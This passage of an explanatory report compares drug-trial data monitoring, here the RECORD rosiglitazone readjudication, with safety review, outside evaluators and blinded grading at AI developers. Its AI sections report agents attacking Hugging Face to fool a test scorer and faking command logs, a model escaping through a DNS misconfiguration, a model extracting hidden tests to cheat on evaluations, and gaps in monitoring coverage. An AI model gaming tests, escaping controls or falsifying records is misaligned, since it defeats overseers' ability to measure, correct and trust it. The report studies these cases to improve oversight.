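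Blinded reviewers then classified each event under both RECORD's original definitions and the newer FDA ones. For suspected heart attacks, one pair of physicians applied the original definition and a different pair applied the FDA's. Duke's statisticians received the treatment codes in a separate transfer and kept them from the clinical team until all adjudication was finished.

### What changed in the results

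The second adjudication added deaths to the cardiovascular total but hardly changed the comparison between the groups. In *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*, Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013) used a composite endpoint of cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke, and counted deaths of unknown cause as cardiovascular. Each cell below gives the hazard ratio and its 95% interval, then the number of patients with an event on rosiglitazone and on control.

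| Outcome | Original committee | Duke, original definitions | Duke, FDA definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.93 (0.74 to 1.15); 154 and 165 | 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17); 181 and 188 | 0.97 (0.79 to 1.18); 186 and 191 |
| Cardiovascular or unexplained death | 0.84 (0.59 to 1.18); 60 and 71 | 0.90 (0.68 to 1.21); 88 and 96 | 0.90 (0.68 to 1.21); 88 and 96 |
| Heart attack | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63); 64 and 56 | 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59); 68 and 60 | 1.15 (0.82 to 1.62); 72 and 62 |
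| Stroke | 0.72 (0.49 to 1.06); 46 and 63 | 0.79 (0.54 to 1.14); 50 and 63 | 0.82 (0.57 to 1.18); 53 and 64 |
| Death from any cause | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08); 136 and 157 | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08); 139 and 160 | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08); 139 and 160 |

The original committee had already recorded most of the new cardiovascular deaths, but in a different category. If a patient with cancer had died after a long gap in the records, the original committee tended to attribute the death to cancer, while Duke tended to call it unexplained. The committees disagreed about 52 of the 251 deaths that both classified. But the reclassified deaths were spread fairly evenly between the groups, so the ratio rose only from 0.84 to 0.90.

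The heart attack counts are the best test of Marciniak's suspicion. Using the original definition, Duke found 11 heart attacks that the original committee had not counted, five on rosiglitazone and six on control. It rejected three that the committee had counted, one on rosiglitazone and two on control. The net change was four more in each group, whereas Marciniak said 15 more in one group would change the result. If the trial's staff had been missing heart attacks mainly in the rosiglitazone group, and the evidence was still in the files Duke received, Duke should have found some of them.

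Duke also tested whether publicity about the drug had affected the trial. Under the FDA's definitions, the hazard ratio for the composite was 0.95 before the interim report came out in June 2007 and 0.97 for the whole trial, which gives no sign of an effect. For RECORD's own endpoint, however, the original committee confirmed more events on rosiglitazone than on control before the report (217 to 202) and fewer afterward (104 to 121). This reversal could easily be chance, but Duke could not check it fully because it did not readjudicate admissions for heart failure, angina or other heart problems. For the same reason, Mahaffey and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether the drug had met its noninferiority limit.

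The files were often poor. Even after the queries, Duke could not establish a cause for 120 of the 314 deaths. Under the FDA's definitions, its physicians considered the information sufficient for 94% of the strokes and 78% of the heart attacks but only 45.5% of the deaths. Limiting the analysis to events with enough information gave similar hazard ratios, 1.01 for the composite and 1.09 for heart attacks, with wider confidence intervals.

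### The argument over Duke's result

Most of the FDA's staff thought Duke had upheld the original result. According to MDedge, Preston Dunnmon, a medical reviewer, told the 2013 advisory meeting that Duke's work was comprehensive and that he saw no convincing evidence anyone had manipulated RECORD's safety outcomes. Three of Marciniak's superiors called the mortality data "reassuring". FDA staff still criticised the trial. One reviewer quoted by CardioExchange praised Duke's analysis of deaths but wrote that no amount of analytical rigour could make up for RECORD's weak design.

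Nissen objected that GlaxoSmithKline had supplied the files. He told Husten (*Report on the RECORD Trial Released*, 2013) that the company faced lawsuits over the drug and so had a strong incentive to provide information that would bias the outcome. Marciniak similarly argued at the meeting that the company might not have given Duke complete data and that the FDA should have sent the files itself, according to BioCentury's *FDA defends RECORD data* (2013).

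Neither man's argument is evidence that the company withheld anything. But Duke's results can't rule that out, because Duke would have had no way of knowing if the company had removed the most damaging documents. Having the FDA send Duke its own copies would have been a sensible precaution. But Marciniak also accused the company of giving the FDA incomplete data, so comparing the FDA's files with the ones Duke received would have been a better check.

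The company paid for the readjudication and removed the treatment information from the records before sending them to Duke. Mahaffey had received grants and consulting fees from the company. Three leaders of the original trial were co-authors of Duke's papers, including Michel Komajda, who had chaired the original adjudication committee. Neither they nor anyone from the company classified events for Duke. Still, the readjudication was meant to settle doubts about the trial, and it would have been more convincing if the people who ran the trial had not helped write the papers.

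Marciniak weakened his case by attacking Duke's reputation. He argued that its dependence on industry money made it unreliable and brought up a disgraced Duke scientist who had no connection with the institute. His superiors rejected these attacks and noted that nobody had assigned him to write the memos. Nissen accused the FDA of choosing a panel that would excuse its earlier decisions. By CardioExchange's rough count, most of the 2010 advisers who did not return in 2013 had voted to restrict or withdraw the drug, but so had about two-thirds of the whole 2010 panel, so this is weak evidence of stacking.

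### The 2013 vote and the end of the restrictions

The advisers met on 5 and 6 June 2013. Healio (2013) reports that most of them accepted that the drug had not raised mortality in RECORD, but that they criticised the trial's design and the reliability of its cardiovascular endpoints. On the restrictions, Managed Healthcare Executive gives these votes:

| Option | Votes |
|---|---|
| Modify the restrictions | 13 |
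| Remove them | 7 |
| Keep them | 5 |
| Withdraw the drug | 1 |

The FDA lifted the limits on prescribing and dispensing in November 2013. Woodcock describes the agency's concern as "considerably reduced" in the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2014). Doctors still had to be offered training on the drug's risks (Citeline, *FDA Replaces Avandia REMS Distribution Restrictions With Prescriber Training*) until the FDA ended the whole programme in December 2015 (FDA, 2015).

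The agency wrote in its notice, *Rosiglitazone-containing Diabetes Medicines* (2013), that recent data "do not show an increased risk of heart attack" compared with metformin and sulfonylureas. That is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the risk is no higher. Mahaffey and colleagues wrote that their results could not exclude an increase of about 60%. The decision had little practical effect because American prescriptions had already fallen from 5.1 million in 2008 to about 12,600 in 2012.

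### What a second adjudication can and cannot repair

Readjudication can correct events that the first committee misclassified. It can also recover events that were recorded but never referred for adjudication, which was Sharfstein's main worry. Duke did both, and the hazard ratios hardly changed. This is good evidence that the original committee's decisions were not what made rosiglitazone look safe.

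Readjudication cannot recover events that nobody recorded. Only 83% of patients had complete follow-up for heart attacks and strokes, and Duke had about 2,100 fewer person-years of follow-up for these events than for deaths. At the usual rate, patients in both groups together would have had about 12 heart attacks in that time. The missing follow-up could therefore include the 15 extra heart attacks in Marciniak's calculation only if the missing patients had an unusually high rate and nearly all the unrecorded heart attacks were in the rosiglitazone group. No similar estimate is possible for patients who kept attending but whose doctors never investigated their chest pain.

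Readjudication also can't correct for what patients took during the trial. According to Nissen, the company acknowledged that 40% of patients were no longer taking rosiglitazone by the end. If the drug raised the risk by 43% while people took it, and they were off it for a fifth of the follow-up, the expected risk ratio would be about 1.34. More patients in the rosiglitazone group took statins, which prevent heart attacks, although Home and colleagues calculated that this could have lowered the ratio by no more than 2%.

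Duke's search added only eight heart attacks to the 120 in the original report. A trial needs about 330 heart attacks to have a 90% chance of detecting a 43% increase in risk. With 128, the chance is about 50%, even if every patient takes the drug and every doctor reports perfectly. Mahaffey and colleagues concluded that settling the question would take a large, double-blind randomised trial, and noted that the FDA had put the TIDE trial on hold.

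## Safety review bodies inside frontier AI developers

When Duke reclassified RECORD's events, it worked from files that GlaxoSmithKline had prepared. People who check a frontier AI developer's safety tests depend on the developer in a similar way, because it holds the model, the test results and the records of what the model did. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. Behaviour tests check for signs that it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. Someone then has to decide whether, given the results, the company can train the model further, let its staff use it, or release it.

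### Who reviews and who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI has two safety review bodies. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from different departments recommends the safeguards a model needs. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees management's decisions.

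The framework has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, on 1 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

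OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company reaches such conclusions. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. Staff first test a model and compare the results with scores, fixed in advance, that would suggest it has reached a threshold. They then consider other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and make a "holistic judgment". The preset scores are rather like a DMC's stopping boundary, since they prompt a decision but don't determine it. The document doesn't list them. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. A DMC reasons similarly when it accepts weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

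The main weakness is how information reaches the board. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, examined an earlier version of the Preparedness Framework, in which the chief executive appointed the advisory group after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and nothing protected members from removal. If the technical staff reported a danger and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board therefore relied on people the chief executive had chosen for the information it needed to check the chief executive.

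OpenAI had made the board committee independent a month before Caputo wrote. OpenAI named Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The other members were the head of the website Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

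OpenAI's committee has more power than a DMC. But a DMC reviews results without the sponsor present, while OpenAI's executives brief the committee on safety tests. The committee also meets regularly with the safety and security teams, which gives it a second source of information, although those teams also work for OpenAI.

Under the governance framework, OpenAI "may" ask outside experts to advise the Safety Advisory Group, but it is not required to. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company also planned an advisory Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders.

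### The pauses of 2026 and the shelved release

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by running commands on a computer. The OpenAI agents were supposed to be taking a hacking test in isolation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

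The board committee's power to delay a release could not have prevented this attack, because there was no release to delay. The governance framework mainly covers models OpenAI has deployed externally, and internal use only in some cases. A DMC, by contrast, reviews a trial while patients are still taking the drug. A review timed to a product launch is closer to a regulator's review of a finished trial, and it comes too late if a model can do damage while the company is still testing it.

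OpenAI then slowed its work several times. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The company was also preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework. It restarted the run on 28 August.

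A second pause followed an incident on 20 September. A model in training exploited a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on *Managing frontier AI risk*, the account of its safeguards that OpenAI published in November. Throughout training, OpenAI now requires "safety cases", which are arguments backed by evidence that a model is behaving as intended. It has also built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

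In late September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept delay and expense for safety. The two training pauses followed incidents in which models got past the company's controls. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence about its reviews, because internal tests found the problem before the public had the model. But the news reports attribute these decisions to OpenAI as a whole. To judge the advisory group, an outsider would need to know what it recommended before each decision, and whether management agreed at once or only after an argument.

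### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After the attack, OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check its main findings. It also worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the outside groups' findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt came from Redwood on a contract with METR.

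They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by misusing a shared store of software packages. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Many had received test problems that were impossible to solve in the required way, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The report is frank about the terms of the investigation:

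| Matter | Terms |
|---|---|
| Dates covered | 26 June to 13 July 2026, set by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI. Six resembled questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh |
| Time at OpenAI | Two days planned, six in the end |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from their message board, supplied by OpenAI |
| Main model | No access, because OpenAI had locked it away |
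| Staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the outline of the scope and terms |

OpenAI chose the investigation's dates to cover the period from when a model first gained administrator access to the software store until the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or planned fixes. They could therefore describe the attack in detail, but could not explain how training had produced the behaviour or assess whether it was likely to happen again.

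OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. This is like sending an adjudication committee only the heart attacks that hospitals reported. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI gave them a better one, made up of 1,196 transcripts from a search for any agent that had used the main message board.

They then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their sample accounted for well over 95% of the activity. Duke could not check GlaxoSmithKline's files for gaps in this way. But because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, the check would detect a careless search more easily than a deliberate removal of matching records from both.

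In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the agents had also faked part of the record of which commands they ran. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to notice. Drug trials have no real equivalent, because patients don't alter their hospital records to mislead adjudicators.

The three investigators could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. The model made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and its analysis tended to adopt the attacking agents' view of what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberately misleading analysis but could not rule it out. Having a different developer's model analyze the transcripts as well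 would have reduced that risk.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and the company allowed 30 in the public version. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclose that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. DMC members who hope for another appointment face similar pressure, but few trial reports discuss it so openly.

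Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI published its own report on the same day as the independent firms. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, so their work does not confirm it.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents defied users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review future investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the main model, and its training was outside their scope.

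### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Before the attack, METR had run its own tests of developers' models and reviewed some of what the developers wrote about the risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks they pose. METR (2026) read the full text of one, on the danger that a model might sabotage the company's work, and judged whether the redactions in the public version were justified. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of another report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

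METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* relied less on the developers' own reports. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the same access as its staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

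Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, so these terms appear to be a concession.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company plans three tiers of access:

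- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons.
- In the second, they get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- In the third, which so far is METR's, they have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

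On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that had signed agreements with the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess behaviour and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will examine models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's behaviour tests during a six-week pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the pilot will take place on site.

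Apollo's terms are the clearest example of how much control OpenAI keeps. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, reproduces several of them. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

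If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo needs the system's logs to confirm this before publishing it as fact. Without them, it can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm an employee's claim, which gives readers very little to act on.

Critics mainly complain that OpenAI promised more than this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he would grant. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside teams and chooses which employees they can interview. It added that OpenAI had acknowledged METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's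 parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the blog post, which welcomes the pilot and praises the choice of assessors, also concludes that the terms fall short of the promise.

A developer's choice of interviewees matters more than its choice of assessors, because an assessor who talks only to selected employees may never meet the one who objected. Trial sponsors usually choose a DMC's members too, but those members see results for every patient.

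### How the arrangements compare with a DMC

The table compares a DMC in a company's trial with OpenAI's two bodies and METR's team at Anthropic. "Not stated" marks points that OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the board committee does not address.

| | DMC | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's board committee | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | Usually the sponsor | Chief executive, after consulting the board, in the version Caputo examined | Not stated | Anthropic chose METR |
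| Who pays | Sponsor | OpenAI, as employer | Not stated | METR's standard policy is to take no payment |
| Financial ties | None of significance, under FDA guidance | Members work for OpenAI; equity unknown | Not stated | Anthropic's policy is that evaluators should hold no equity |
| Are executives kept from the results? | Yes, until the committee needs to share them | No, members are company leaders | No, company leadership briefs it | No |
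| Access to raw data | Results by group, and further analyses on request | Reports from technical staff; direct access unknown | Briefings and reports; direct access not stated | Internal systems, with some exclusions |
| Written rules | Charter | Preparedness Framework | Role announced in 2024; charter not stated | Negotiated terms of access |
| Power to stop | Advice only | Advice only | Can delay a release, with the full board | None reported |
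| What the public sees | Often little, usually after the trial | Test results, in reports that accompany a model | Not stated | Findings, with redactions METR can question |

METR is better protected from financial pressure than most DMCs. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it has the money to keep working even if it displeases a developer. It still depends on developers for access, and free use of their models can be worth a lot, such as the $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation.

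A DMC has regulatory backing that METR lacks. The FDA can ask for the committee's records after the trial and refuse to approve the drug. If a developer ignores an evaluator's advice, the evaluator has to rely mainly on publishing its findings, so redaction rules matter more than they would for a DMC.

### Voluntary promises and legal duties

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, encourages outside checks. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the accord as one reason for their new arrangements. According to the blog post on OpenAI's pilot, the pilot may satisfy the accord but still fall short of Altman's separate promise of employee-level access.

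California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires OpenAI to have a safety framework and to produce reports on covered models. OpenAI's governance framework serves as that safety framework and as the company's public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Its legal department manages updates, and the board committee sees material changes.

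Companies that sign the European code must make someone responsible for checking that their risk management is adequate, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not require that person to come from outside the company, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025).

Lawsuits may reveal more than any of these documents. They have made several companies' DMC charters public, and California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, could do the same for the advisory group's recommendations. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents of "loss of control". This is an allegation, and OpenAI may dispute the count.

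### Internal auditors and protected reviewers

Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers set up internal audit, which is already standard in listed companies and banks. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work and report directly to the board, so executives can't filter what they find. A developer could employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or employ a chief audit executive to oversee outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour the last option because the chief audit executive, as an employee, could see the most sensitive material, while the specialists would add expertise and credibility.

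The auditors could work at three levels:

| Level | What they would check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests detect dangerous capabilities and safeguards block misuse | Expensive, and soon out of date |
| Systems | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in practice | Disrupts important infrastructure |
| Governance | Whether review groups, release decisions and escalation work as written | Says little about the model itself |

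Internal audit checks whether a company followed its own review process, whereas a DMC looks at a trial's results and judges whether the trial should continue. An auditor at the governance level might check, for OpenAI's last ten releases, whether the advisory group had seen every relevant test and whether management had recorded its reasons whenever it rejected advice. The auditor could find that everyone had followed the rules for a model that was still dangerous. The audit would nonetheless address Caputo's worry about the board, because the directors would learn whether someone had left out a warning before it reached them.

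Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss the chance to correct a fault before about three releases. They suggest auditing governance infrequently, because it changes slowly, and repeating tests of a model often. They also cite earlier work by Jonas Schuett, who argued for internal audit at AI developers but warned that auditors might struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company led by its founders.

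Caputo would instead give the existing reviewers more protection, like that of independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The board would have to ratify appointments to the Safety Advisory Group, its members would be protected from removal, and a separate fund would pay for their work so that their funding did not depend on the company's growth. The reviewers would remain employees, so they would know the models far better than a DMC's part-time members know a drug. They would also share more of their colleagues' loyalties, and might own company shares unless the rules forbade it.

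These protections depend on a board that can stand up to the chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman because, in its view, he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days he was reinstated and the board was being replaced. Anthropic tried to avoid this weakness by creating a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial interest in the company, and its power over the company was designed to grow over time. Caputo reports that Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School doubted that either company's structure would restrain the profit motive, and Caputo regards the events at OpenAI as support for that view. He therefore wants government regulation even if companies adopt everything he proposes.

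## Applying separated review and blinded grading to AI developers' own tests

A developer could adopt parts of the trial structure without waiting for the regulation that Caputo wants. The main reason to do so is that the developer has a stake in its own results, though that stake does little harm unless the results depend on judgment. The argument also assumes that outsiders can make those judgments without knowing things that might sway them, and that someone can hold the developer to the outcome.

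A drug company always wants its trial to show fewer heart attacks on its drug, but an AI developer's interests are more mixed. A finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking can delay its release, but also shows customers and investors how capable the model is. Some staff may also be quicker than others to see danger. Readers will therefore find it hard to guess which way a developer's own graders lean, and so can't correct for their bias. Blinding the graders helps reduce bias in either direction.

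### How scoring changes a result

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the model's successes and failures to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model would complete half the time.

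The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case it planted code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests for the task. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
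| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

As in EXCEL, the result depended on the definition used. The same runs gave a limit for the model of a day and a half of human work under one definition and nearly seven weeks under another. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

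Counting cheating as failure measures how much work the model completes within the rules. That measure suits someone who wants to use the model, but someone worried about hacking might reply that finding the hidden tests also took skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so that option is less neutral than it looks.

METR set its usual rule before the test, so nobody can suspect METR of picking 11.3 hours to suit OpenAI. But METR didn't rely on that figure when it judged that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

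Classification matters just as much in Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the figure was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On the index's scale, Claude "collaborates" if it does large pieces of a task under close direction, and "leads" if it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was rated at one of these levels or higher, so more than 64% was rated "collaborates". A slightly more generous rater who moved a tenth of that work up to "leads" would have reported about 32%.

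Anthropic disclosed in its September post on the index that its own models made the ratings. If the same kind of rater scored both months, a small difference in strictness can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. Outsiders could check the ratings by scoring a random sample of tasks without knowing the month or the model's rating.

Some evidence suggests that models can do simpler classification well. Anthropic had a model sort coding sessions by purpose and compared its labels with automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions it labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. The comparison doesn't show how many sessions with code changes the model put under other labels, and no automatic record can settle whether Claude led a task.

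Surveying staff instead also has problems. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey about use of the model. METR criticized the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

Even when outsiders take the measurements, the developer may still decide what they mean. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In a comment reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder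 responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said the company would publish its own assessment in the coming weeks. In a clinical trial, a charter would have named the people who decide whether a threshold has been crossed before anyone took the measurement.

### An invented test

Suppose a developer runs a new model 400 times on tasks that it could finish faster by breaking a restriction. An automatic monitor flags 30 runs. The developer has promised to pause if the model breaks the restriction in at least 20 runs (5%).

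The company's own staff read the 30 flagged runs and confirm 14 violations, or 3.5% of all runs. A panel reads the same flagged runs without knowing which model produced them and confirms 24, or 6%. Work would stop if the company used the panel's count, but it would continue under the staff's.

The staff may be right. In some of the disputed runs, the model may have tried a forbidden command, failed and given up, and the written definition may not cover failed attempts. The developer could check by having other staff grade the runs blind. If they confirm about 24, knowing which model they were grading probably made the first group lenient. If they confirm about 14, the staff and the panel are reading the definition differently, and it needs rewriting.

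The panel also can't find violations in runs it doesn't receive. Suppose it reads a random 74 of the 370 unflagged runs and finds two more violations. Because it read a fifth of those runs, the best estimate is that the monitor missed ten violations, which would bring the total to 34, or 8.5%. An estimate based on two cases is very rough, and the monitor could plausibly have missed anywhere from about 3 to 35, but even three would raise the total to 27.

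Real monitoring is much more selective. Raj reports that around 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time. The company's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passes about 50 of the highest-priority ones, or one in 2,000, to people. A panel that received only those 50 could learn nothing about the other 99,950, even if it judged all 50 correctly.

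A random sample helps, but it has to be large. If reviewers find no serious case among *n* randomly chosen transcripts, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. With 100,000 transcripts a week, a clean sample of 50 would still allow a rate of 6%, or 6,000 serious cases a week. A clean sample of 3,000 would lower the limit to 100 cases a week.

### Who would do what

Blinding graders is mostly clerical work. Someone removes model names, dates and references to safeguards from the outputs, then mixes in outputs from an older model and from the new model with its safeguards switched off. Two graders then judge the outputs and a third settles disagreements, as in a trial. The developer publishes how often the graders agreed.

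The charter would set how many runs to do, what counts as a violation, how to treat cheating, how runs reach the panel and what result triggers a pause. The tests themselves would soon need replacing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now master within months tests meant to challenge them for years. Each charter would therefore have to cover a single round of testing, with any changes made before the results come in.

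Later changes are less suspicious if the developer records them openly. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in the change log of its GPT-6 Astra safety report that it had updated some of its alignment tests and put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. Readers can see that the change came after the original report. A charter could also require the developer to explain the change and keep the old scores beside the new ones.

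A separate analyst would do the independent statistician's job. The analyst would hold the key that links each output to a model and its safeguards, draw the random sample, and match grades to models only once the grades were final. The panel would see the resulting rates before executives did and send the executives a written recommendation. Seeing the rates one day earlier might be enough. The panel's view would then be on record, so if executives ordered more runs in the hope of a better count, or loosened the definition, the record would show it.

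### A lower bar for pausing

OpenAI applied a precautionary bar in August, when it decided after a few days of internal tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model that became GPT-6 Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the same preliminary evidence, along with the Hugging Face attack, as a reason for strengthening safeguards throughout training. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

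The September finding suggests that the August alarm was justified, though the same company made both judgments. The pause also caused fairly little disruption, because it covered only some of the work and OpenAI could lift it. A drug whose trial stops because of a false alarm may never get another trial, but a developer can resume training from a saved copy of the model. The argument for pausing on less evidence of harm is therefore stronger in AI development than in medicine, at least until rivals take advantage of the delay.

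"Cannot rule out" is vague until someone attaches a number to it. In the invented test, the company could write its 5% threshold in three ways, using a 95% confidence interval for the first and last:

| Rule | Violations needed in 400 runs | Staff count of 14 | Panel count of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause unless the test rules out a rate of 5% | 12 | Pause | Pause |
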